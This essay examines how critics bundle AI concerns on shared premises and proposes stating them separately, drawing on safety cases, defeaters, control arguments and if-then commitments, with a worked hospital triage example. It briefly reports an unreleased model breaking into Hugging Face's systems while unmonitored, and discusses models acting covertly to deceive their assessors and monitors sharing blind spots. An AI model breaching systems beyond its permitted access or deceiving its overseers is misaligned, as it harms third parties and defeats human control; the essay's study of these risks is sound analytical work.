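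Sometimes people drop a concern when the shared premise weakens, even though the concern doesn't depend on it. Critics fear this outcome most, but the evidence for it is only suggestive. None of the seven cases contains a clear example of critics withdrawing an independent concern because the shared premise had failed. The evidence consists of reports about audiences. Salvaggio thought that people stopped listening when they heard "stochastic parrots", and The Algorithmic Bridge claims that nearly everyone outside AI ethics had come to treat the field's other arguments as "not worth considering". Neither writer gave figures. The pattern may still be common, since forgotten concerns leave little evidence for researchers to find.

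A conclusion can also stay the same while the reasons given for it change. The debate about a sudden jump is the main example, and Adamczewski described the change while it was happening. There is good evidence that the published reasons changed, but much weaker evidence about how many people changed their minds. In an online discussion with Garfinkel, one participant thought that some researchers had raised new concerns, while others, such as Christiano, might only have started explaining in public what they had always believed. *A long reply to Ben Garfinkel on Scrutinizing Classic AI Risk Arguments* objects that several of the arguments Garfinkel criticised do not appear in the original texts.

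In the last pattern, a premise returns after critics have moved on. This happened with the sudden jump and with biological weapons. Both premises came back in a changed form, so people weren't wrong to give up the original claims. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, traces two publications of that year to the old chain of reasoning from an intelligence explosion to superintelligence to lethal misalignment: the forecast *AI 2027* and Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* connects the premise to different concerns, including AI-enabled autocracies, new weapons of mass destruction and the moral status of digital beings. Some of these concerns already depend on the returning premise and would lose support if the explosion didn't happen.

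### Why groups bundle their concerns

One reason is that groups may need each other's votes. Suppose four members of an 11-member council want to ban face recognition because of its errors, and three others because of surveillance. Neither group has a majority without the other, so they have good reason to present a single case. If a better algorithm then satisfies the first four, the ban fails, even though nobody has answered the other three members' objection to surveillance.

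In that example everyone knows why they are voting. *Conflationary Alliances*, by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, describes alliances whose members don't realise how much they differ, such as people who campaign together for justice while meaning different things by it. Clarifying the word might split them, so a group like this always has to choose between being clear and staying together. Critch had informally asked about thirty people what they meant by "consciousness" and remembered 17 different answers. Most people seemed surprised to hear the others' answers.

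Critch's idea fits two of the seven cases well, those involving the phrases "stochastic parrot" and "meaningful human control". It fits face recognition less well, because the ACLU and others said that errors and surveillance were separate problems. Critch had found no scholarly work on how such alliances behave, so the claim that they resist clarification is an untested observation.

People also bundle concerns when they shorten them. A paper may discuss six problems but name only one in its title, which is all most people see. The Algorithmic Bridge says the parrot became "an ideological flag emptied of meaning". It also suggests that the bundling was partly tactical, because ethicists who wanted to blame companies for the harm AI does needed to show that the software had no mind of its own, and the easiest way was to ridicule what it could do. That made an argument about corporate responsibility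 seem to depend on the software being incompetent, although a company can be just as responsible for a product that works.

Journalists and lawmakers like harms they can measure. A mistaken match is easier to report than the fact that some people stayed away from a protest. Virginia could write an accuracy standard into its law, but no comparable number exists for being watched too much. Campaigners also have evidence about which messages work. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that the public worries more about AI when it hears about jobs, relationships and mental health than when it hears about extinction. Advocates who act on this will lead with the harm that moves people most, which may not be the harm with the best evidence.

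Loyalty to a side can also lead people to accept several arguments as a bundle. Kumar, Themelis and colleagues, in a 2026 essay from a philosophy and psychology lab at Boston University, describe a typical critique that says language models are stochastic parrots, data centres use too much water and training data is stolen. They think that many writers, artists and academics feel threatened by AI and accept any argument against it they come across. They add that opposing AI shows which side someone is on, and that questioning one of the arguments invites attacks from friends. They accept that people's motives don't refute their arguments, and say that AI executives deceive themselves too.

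Their account is plausible, but they offer little evidence for it, and one piece of that evidence is weak. They say that environmental worries about data centres rose sharply only after people had come to dislike AI for other reasons. But Strubell and colleagues published their energy estimates in 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT. The worries may also have grown because electricity demand grew.

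### Why people are slow to revise

Some people still scold their friends for asking a chatbot a few questions. Of the seven cases, this is the clearest example of people keeping a concern without good reason. Group loyalty could explain it, but so could *belief perseverance*, the tendency to keep believing something after the evidence for it is gone, which doesn't require group pressure.

Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, gave students two invented case studies, one of a successful firefighter and one of an unsuccessful one. For half the students the successful man took risks, and for the other half he was cautious. In their second experiment, a third of the 60 students wrote an explanation of the pattern and then learned that the cases were fictitious. Another third learned this without writing anything, and the rest never learned it. All of them then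 predicted how often good and bad firefighters would choose the risky answer to new questions. The figures below are the prediction for good firefighters minus the prediction for bad ones, in percentage points:

| What happened after the case studies | Saw a successful risk-taker | Saw a successful cautious man | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody corrected them | +42.1 | −38.5 | 80.6 |
| They explained the pattern, then learned it was invented | +37.1 | −30.5 | 67.6 |
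| They learned it was invented, without explaining it | +26.1 | −9.9 | 36.0 |

If the correction had worked completely, the gap in the last two rows would have been about zero. Writing an explanation nearly doubled the gap that remained. The students had thought of reasons why bold or careful people might fight fires well, and they still had those reasons after the evidence was gone. Similarly, someone who knows that data centres cool machines by evaporating water may still find a bottle of water per email believable after hearing that the figure is wrong. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* cites studies in which people showed less belief perseverance after writing an explanation for an alternative claim.

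This explains only part of what happened in the seven cases. Anderson and colleagues could say how much the students should have changed their beliefs because the correction removed all of the evidence. Most of the seven premises lost only some of their support, so it is much harder to say that a critic changed their beliefs too little. Anderson and colleagues also accepted that keeping a belief can be reasonable if the discredited evidence led someone to notice a real mechanism or remember better evidence. A critic who still objects to face recognition may have one of these reasons.

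Corrections can also work. In *Debriefing works*, people who had seen fake news stories believed them less a week after a detailed correction, and found them less believable than fake stories they had never seen. *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments* finds that the usual brief corrections are most likely to fail on partisan subjects. A thorough correction that people then had to affirm returned their beliefs to where they would otherwise have been, although nobody knows how long the effect lasts. Google's researchers published their correction to the claim that training a model emitted as much carbon as five cars two years later, in a technical paper, and few people who had heard the claim received a correction as thorough as those in the studies.

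A group may also be slow to give up a weak premise because its members rely on one another. Garfinkel saw no clear reason why Christiano's influential 2018 case against a sudden jump could not have been written in the mid-2000s, and said that Hanson and Grace had published good criticisms more than a decade earlier. He felt "something went wrong" in how the community had reasoned, but wasn't sure what. Another participant suspected that people had deferred too much. If everyone assumes somebody else has checked the argument, a group can keep a weak premise for years, even though each member would drop it after examining it.

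### Whether concerns compete for attention

Some critics want others to stop raising a concern because they think it takes attention from a more important one. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a *Nature* editorial that told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". If concerns did compete for attention in this way, stating several separately would weaken each one.

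*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits, except for a control group that read none. Everyone then rated what AI could cause, how likely it was within ten years, or how much it would matter.

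The headlines about catastrophe made people think AI more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. These were their effects on ratings of immediate harms:

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI can cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| They are likely within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| They would matter if they happened (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

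Only the drop of 0.42 fits the idea of distraction. It just missed statistical significance after correction for many comparisons, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. Of the other changes, only the first, an increase of 0.18, remained significant after the correction. People in every group also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. Hoes and Gilardi reasonably conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction.

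The experiments measured what people said in a survey after reading a few headlines, so they could not show whether talk of extinction takes up legislators' time or researchers' grants. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group, objects that people treat future superintelligence as a given and let it constrain every other policy choice. That complaint is more about governments and funders than about newspaper readers. Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones, in a University of Zurich announcement.

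The experiments also did not test what happens when a premise fails. To test that, researchers would need to show people a bundled critique, refute the shared premise for half of the participants, and then ask everyone about the concerns that don't depend on it. If the participants who learned that face recognition had become accurate cared less about surveillance than the others did, that would be good evidence that audiences drop concerns without cause.

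### How opponents use a refuted claim

Opponents of a critique sometimes treat the refutation of one claim as a refutation of the whole critique. In August 2025 David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, wrote that "Doomer narratives were wrong", as reported in Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). In the full post, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), he wrote that these narratives had predicted a rapid takeoff by one model, but that the leading models were performing about equally well and companies kept overtaking each other.

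That was good evidence against one system leaving all the others behind, and Sacks allowed that the situation could change. But years earlier, many of the people he called doomers had already stopped relying on a sudden jump. Fortune (2025) also described doomer narratives as assuming that one model would suddenly take off, a description that fits Bostrom's 2014 argument but not Carlsmith's 2021 argument. The situation Sacks observed even makes one concern worse. If several companies have similar models and some publish the weights, as he hoped American companies would, it becomes harder to keep dangerous biological knowledge from people who would misuse it.

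Sacks also dismissed predictions of mass job losses, but on the separate ground that people still had to prompt the models and check their work. He was right to keep the two arguments separate, because readers could judge his claim about jobs without settling the one about takeoff. His argument about jobs has since weakened, because AI agents can now finish longer tasks without help.

If every step of an argument is necessary, opponents are right to reject the whole argument over one false claim. El Louadi treats the two 2025 publications as a chain to test link by link. But it is hard to know whether a given step is necessary. According to *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, several reviewers of Yudkowsky and Soares's book thought it assumed a sudden leap, because without one people could apply what they learned from weaker systems to stronger ones. Yudkowsky and Soares maintain that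 alignment would fail even if progress were gradual.

*Continuity Assumptions* offers a more precise way to disagree. It identifies 13 items in one of Yudkowsky's numbered lists of reasons to expect disaster for which a sudden jump is the whole point or a large part of the difficulty. It also warns that "continuity does not imply safety". A reader who expects gradual progress can ask for new support for those 13 points, but still has to answer the others.

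## How to state concerns separately in advance

Somebody other than Yudkowsky had to work out which of his reasons relied on a sudden jump. Critics can do this sorting themselves before they publish, while they still remember why they believe each point:

1. List each concern in a sentence of its own.
2. Write down the factual premise and the moral premise behind it.
3. Mark any factual premise that more than one concern uses.
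4. Ask whether the concern would remain if the technology worked perfectly.
5. Name the evidence that would make you give the concern up.
6. Set a date for checking the premises again.

### A hospital triage system

Suppose an emergency department wants to buy software for *triage*, the job of deciding which patients doctors should see first. Nurses do this now. In a trial the software missed more seriously ill patients than the nurses did, so a committee of nurses and patients writes to the hospital that the software is too inaccurate to use. Its members actually have five concerns:

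| Concern | Factual premise | Moral premise | If the software never made a mistake | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | It misses more seriously ill patients than nurses do | The hospital should not make triage more dangerous | Gone | A trial in which it misses no more than nurses do |
| Unequal errors | It misses patients who need an interpreter most often | Triage should be fair to them | Gone | Separate trial results for these patients |
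| Consent | Patients don't know that software ranks them | Patients should have a say in how the hospital assesses them | Remains | A clear notice, and the choice of a nurse |
| Loss of skill | Nurses who stop doing triage get worse at it | The hospital should be able to cope when the software is down | Remains | Regular tests of nurses working without it |
| Accountability | Nobody in particular answers for a wrong ranking | An injured patient should have someone to hold responsible | Nothing to answer for | A named doctor who takes responsibility |

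The shared premise is that the software misses more seriously ill patients than nurses do. The concern about accountability doesn't depend on this premise, because even one wrong ranking raises the question of who is responsible for it. That concern would go away if the software never ranked a patient wrongly.

Now suppose the supplier releases a new version. These are the shares of seriously ill patients missed:

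| Patients | Nurses | First version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need an interpreter | 9% | 16% | 6% |
| Others | 6% | 8% | 3% |

The committee should drop its concern about errors. Whether it should also drop its concern about unequal errors depends on what it meant by "fair". If it meant that no group should be worse off than it was with nurses, the new version passes. If it meant that the gap between the groups should be no wider than the nurses' three percentage points, the new version barely passes. If it meant that no group should face twice the risk of another, the new version fails, as the first version did. The committee should choose one of these moral premises before it sees the results, or its members will be tempted to choose whichever one gives the answer they want.

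They should also say how large the trial must be. If it included only 50 seriously ill patients who needed an interpreter, 6% would be three people, and the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 17%. That range includes the nurses' 9%, so the trial wouldn't show that the software was better than nurses for this group.

The new version does not address consent and may speed up the loss of skill, because nurses will have less reason to check software that is usually right. A yearly review could leave the committee quoting old figures for months after an update. A better rule would be to review the list every 12 months or whenever the supplier changes the software, whichever comes first.

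### Safety cases and recorded doubts

Engineers who must show that a reactor or an aircraft is safe already write their arguments this way. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Its writers divide the main claim into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to check. Feakins (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, traces the method to industries such as aerospace, nuclear power and car making, and wants AI developers to learn more from them.

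Safety engineers have also borrowed the idea of a defeater. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) uses Pollock's distinction between rebutting and undercutting defeaters. If the hospital wrote a safety case for its software, a new trial with worse results would be a rebutting defeater, and the discovery that the first trial had left out night-time patients would be an undercutting one. People who set out only to prove a claim tend to overlook defeaters. *CoDefeater* (2024) cites the crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, as an example of this bias in a safety case.

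*Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard record for each doubt, including its possible impact, the reasons for accepting or dismissing it, and the assumption behind that judgement. The hospital might dismiss the doubt about nurses' skills because nurses will still do triage by hand at night. If it records that assumption and later extends the software to the night shift, anyone reading the record can see that the doubt is open again. Critics could keep the same kind of record, which would help them most when a premise they have given up returns, as happened with biological weapons.

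Writers of safety cases sometimes make a weaker claim so they can be more confident in it. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) gives the example of engineers who are 90% confident that a system meets one safety standard but might be 99% confident that it meets the next lower one. The committee has a similar choice between "this software is dangerous" and "nobody has tested this software on enough patients who need an interpreter". The second claim is less striking, but it still justifies asking for another trial.

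### When two supports share an assumption

Suppose the hospital's manager has two reasons to call the new version safe. It did well on last year's patient records and during a month when nurses checked its rankings. Each reason has a 0.10 chance of being misleading. If they are independent, the chance that both are misleading is 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01.

In *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004) define independence between arguments so that two arguments that each give 90% confidence together give 99%. They thought real arguments would seldom be independent.

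The manager's two supports may share an assumption. Suppose both tests counted patients as seriously ill only if a doctor later admitted them to a ward. If doctors wrongly sent many sick people home, both tests missed those people. Say there is a 0.05 chance that this assumption is badly wrong, in which case both supports fail. Each support must then have a chance *x* of failing for its own reasons when the assumption is right, where

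0.05 + 0.95*x* = 0.10, so *x* ≈ 0.053

The chance that both fail is

0.05 + (0.95 × 0.053²) ≈ 0.053

The second support roughly halved the manager's doubt, though it had seemed to cut it to a tenth. A third test that relied on the same assumption would only reduce the chance that all the supports fail to about 0.050. It would help more to check the assumption, for instance by following up patients whom doctors sent home. If that halved the doubt about the assumption to 0.025, the chance that both existing supports fail would fall to about 0.028.

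Bloomfield and Littlewood show the same limit with software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. If the software handles 4,603 test emergencies without a failure, engineers can be 99% confident that it fails less than once in a thousand emergencies, provided that the tests resemble real ones. If they are only 99% sure that the tests do, their doubt about the software rises from 1% to about 2%. More tests of the same kind cannot reduce that doubt below the 1% that comes from the assumption.

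In another of Bloomfield and Littlewood's examples, each support has a 0.10 chance of resting on a false assumption. Even if the assumption is true, there is a 0.10 chance that the evidence misleads. One such support gives 81% confidence (0.9 × 0.9). A second support protects against a false assumption in the first, and they cautiously give it credit for nothing else. If *r* is the chance that both assumptions are false, the remaining doubt is 0.10(1 − *r*) + *r*:

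| Chance that both assumptions are false | Confidence with two supports |
|---|---|
| 0.10 (they always fail together) | 81% |
| 0.05 | 85.5% |
| 0.01 (as if independent) | 89.1% |
| 0 (never both false) | 90% |

Two supports that always fail together are no better than one. Bloomfield and Littlewood add that finding one false assumption is a reason to doubt the others, because it suggests people understand the system less well than they thought. Choosing supports with different weaknesses could help. For example, the manager could add a study that used deaths and emergency readmissions instead of doctors' decisions.

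However, adding a second argument for a claim doesn't always increase confidence in it. In *The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) found an example in which a second argument cut doubt to a third of its original level, but also cases in which favourable evidence from a second argument lowered overall confidence. They took no position on whether such drops occur when real experts judge real systems.

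The calculation is different when a claim needs all of its parts to hold. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined part of an argument that an AI system posed no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. That part had seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in the whole, the developer would have to be about 99.3% confident in each, since 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95. This favours critics in one respect, because a hospital that calls its software acceptable has to deal with every serious concern, while a critic may need only one good concern to object.

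### Claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability

AI developers can bundle their reassurances just as critics bundle their concerns. An *inability argument* is the claim that a model is safe because it could not cause serious harm even if it tried. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a version in which the developer lists dangerous abilities and presents evidence that the model has none of them. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) develops a version for cyberattacks, using test tasks that stand in for parts of a real attack.

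Such an argument is efficient because one premise supports several reassurances at once. When the premise fails, each of them needs something else:

| Reassurance | Why inability supports it | What it needs once the model has the ability |
|---|---|---|
| The public can use the model | Nobody can misuse an ability it lacks | Refusals and monitoring that withstand determined users |
| Theft of the weights would do little harm | A thief would gain nothing dangerous | Strong security, since a thief can remove the refusals |
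| Staff can test it on ordinary networks | It could not break out | Isolated computers and constant monitoring |
| Its motives hardly matter | It could do little damage | Evidence that it will not try to do harm |

Barrett and colleagues distinguish two arguments that could replace an inability argument. In a *control argument*, developers accept that the model has the ability but claim that safeguards will stop it from causing harm. In a *trustworthiness argument*, they claim that the model will not use the ability harmfully. Both take more work than an inability argument, and developers need to start that work before a model has the ability.

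During testing in the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. So OpenAI's mistaken belief about the model's abilities had also led it to leave out a safeguard against that mistake.

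OpenAI now relies on monitoring, alignment and security, which it calls "reinforcing" safeguards in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The calculation for a shared assumption also applies to these safeguards. OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. If the models that defend the network and the models that monitor for bad behaviour share a blind spot, security and monitoring could fail together.

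Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) comes closer to an unbundled argument. Its section on misaligned models makes eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. It then lists limitations, including that the covert capabilities might be stronger than Anthropic believes. Readers can question one numbered claim at a time, but the claims aren't independent, because a model that was good at acting covertly might also deceive the people assessing its alignment.

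### If-then commitments

In an *if-then commitment*, a developer promises to have certain protections ready if a model reaches a certain capability, and to delay the model if the protections are not ready (Carnegie Endowment, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, 2024).

In its main example, the capability is advising someone well enough to give them a substantial chance, such as more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. This person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. If a model has this capability, the developer may offer it only where determined users would reliably fail to get such advice, and must store it where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. No test can measure the capability exactly, so the developer can leave a margin and act when a model seems to be getting close.

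A conditional commitment like this doesn't assert that any model is dangerous, so people can accept it even if they disagree about the danger. Those who think the danger is close will expect the commitment to lead to safeguards soon, and those who doubt the danger will expect it to require little more than some tests. If everyone who wanted limits on releasing model weights had argued this way in 2023, the studies of early 2024 would have suggested that the condition was not yet met, and nobody would have had to retract anything.

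Companies have acted on several such commitments. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both added safeguards when they could not rule out that new models would help people make biological weapons. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. In December 2025, OpenAI warned that its upcoming models would likely pose a "high" cybersecurity risk (Axios, *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, 2025).

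On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the Critical level of cyber capability. One way for a model to reach that level is to find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. It acted without waiting for proof of danger, as a commitment with a margin should require.

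Eleven days later, OpenAI reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run of such training was still on hold, and new monitoring was adding roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. The slowdown was real, but it is hard to say how much of it was due to the commitment. OpenAI also cited the Hugging Face break-in, and a company might slow down after such an incident even without a prior commitment.

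OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. By then the company had concluded that the model was Critical. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the protections at release as significantly stronger. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company also limited access to those tools and admitted that this would prevent some legitimate defensive work.

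The commitment therefore changed what OpenAI did, but outsiders have less evidence that the safeguards were good enough. OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the first tests and decided when the protections were adequate. Its leaders can reject the advice of its internal safety group, although a board committee oversees them. Less than two weeks after invoking the framework, OpenAI also announced that it would revise the text. The company had a reasonable case, since most of the framework dated from 2023 and models had become dangerous to train as well as to release. But the commitment doesn't bind OpenAI tightly if the company can rewrite it once it applies.

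The Carnegie Endowment primer warned that voluntary commitments would probably not stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. It said early commitments might need escape clauses for when a less careful rival was about to overtake, and predicted that regulation would eventually be necessary. There has been some movement towards regulation. California passed a law on advanced AI in 2025, and *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) examines how the state is implementing it. In May 2026, OpenAI published a document explaining how its practices fit that law and the European Union's code of practice (OpenAI, 2026).

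*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* makes a different objection. It argues that if people had written thresholds in 2020, they might have promised to pause when an AI showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. Models have since shown such behaviour, and companies have carried on. The essay says developers should act as though they had made those promises. That is unfair to companies that never agreed to them, and "what looks like" deception is too vague for a good threshold. But the essay shows the value of writing a threshold down early, before people get used to behaviour that would once have alarmed them.

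If-then commitments also suit some harms better than others. The Carnegie Endowment primer recommends them mainly for disasters that people can and should prevent, and says harms that build up through many small incidents may have to be addressed as they appear. Nurses would lose their skills gradually, so no single threshold for the software would protect those skills, and the hospital would have to keep testing the nurses.

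### What unbundling costs

Stating concerns separately makes it easier for opponents to divide a coalition, which is one reason groups bundle them. The hospital could win over the patients on the committee with a notice and the choice of a nurse, then ignore the nurses' worry about their skills. The two groups could agree in advance to support each other's demands while keeping their own reasons. Even then, some patients would stop opposing the software once the hospital had given them what they wanted.

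Listing concerns separately also makes it harder to write a slogan, because a table with five rows won't fit on a poster the way "Too many mistakes" does. The committee could choose a slogan that states a demand, such as "Let patients choose", which would still apply after a software update. But it would probably attract less attention than a story about a patient the software missed.

Stating concerns separately would also leave some of them without a legal basis, because courts and regulators can act only on complaints that the law recognises. Unequal errors may count as discrimination, but few laws protect a nurse's skill at triage. A judge might at least hear about the loss of skill if it were part of a discrimination complaint, but if it were raised separately, it might not be addressed until the hospital changed its policy.

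A list of concerns also gives opponents a choice of targets. *Rigorous Deductive Argumentation for Socially Relevant Issues* (2015) describes a prosecutor who claims that several reasons together prove guilt. This simplifies the prosecutor's task but makes the case fragile, because the defence needs to refute only the weakest reason. Critics can partly avoid this problem by saying which concerns would justify their demand alone. The committee might say that errors alone are a reason not to buy the software, while the lack of consent is a reason to change how the hospital uses it. Opponents may still attack the weakest concern and hope that the audience forgets the rest, but the critics can then point to what they wrote.

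Naming the evidence in advance also creates a risk that people will aim for the test and neglect its purpose. For example, a face recognition program can meet Virginia's 98% standard and still often pick out innocent people. The committee could reduce this risk by writing the moral premise beside each test, so that anyone can ask whether passing the test still serves that premise.

In-principle objections are the hardest to fit into the procedure. Suppose a nurse believes only a person should decide who waits for care. No trial could change the nurse's mind, so the entry for evidence stays blank, and a manager may take the blank as a sign of prejudice. That would be unfair, because moral claims can be reasonable without trial results. People can still test these claims by considering other cases. If the nurse would accept a human colleague who had to follow a scoring chart with no discretion,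 then the nurse isn't simply objecting to letting rules decide who waits. The nurse might answer that a colleague could refuse to follow the chart in an emergency. The objection would then be about the power to refuse, and the hospital could partly meet it by letting nurses overrule the software.

### Which steps people have tried

| Part of the procedure | Who has tried something like it | What remains untested |
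|---|---|---|
| Separate claims with stated premises | Safety engineers, and Anthropic in its risk report | Whether critics with little time or money would do it |
| Asking what perfect technology would leave | Rosert and Sauer, on autonomous weapons | Whether it helps a campaign to succeed |
| Naming the evidence in advance | Companies with if-then commitments | Whether critics would give up a concern when the evidence arrived |
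| Review dates | Anthropic, for its own safety goals | Whether critics would keep to them |

Safety cases for AI are at an early stage. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) noted that no AI company had yet published a comprehensive one. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said developers should have structured safety documents before continuing any of their most advanced reinforcement learning runs, but called full safety cases an "aspirational north star".

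Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* is the closest thing to a review date in use. In February 2026 the company set a goal of finding weaknesses in its biological and chemical safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them, with a target date of 1 January 2027. Anthropic judged its own success and recorded the goal as completed on 6 October. It kept the original wording in a public archive, so readers can check whether the goal changed.

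None of the critics in the seven cases followed the whole procedure, and nobody has compared a bundled critique with the same concerns stated separately. An inexpensive experiment could make this comparison. Half the participants would read the committee's original letter and half would read its table. Everyone would then learn that the new software makes fewer mistakes than nurses. If those who read the table still cared more about consent and the loss of skill than those who read the letter, critics would have evidence that unbundling protects the concerns that don't depend on the shared premise.
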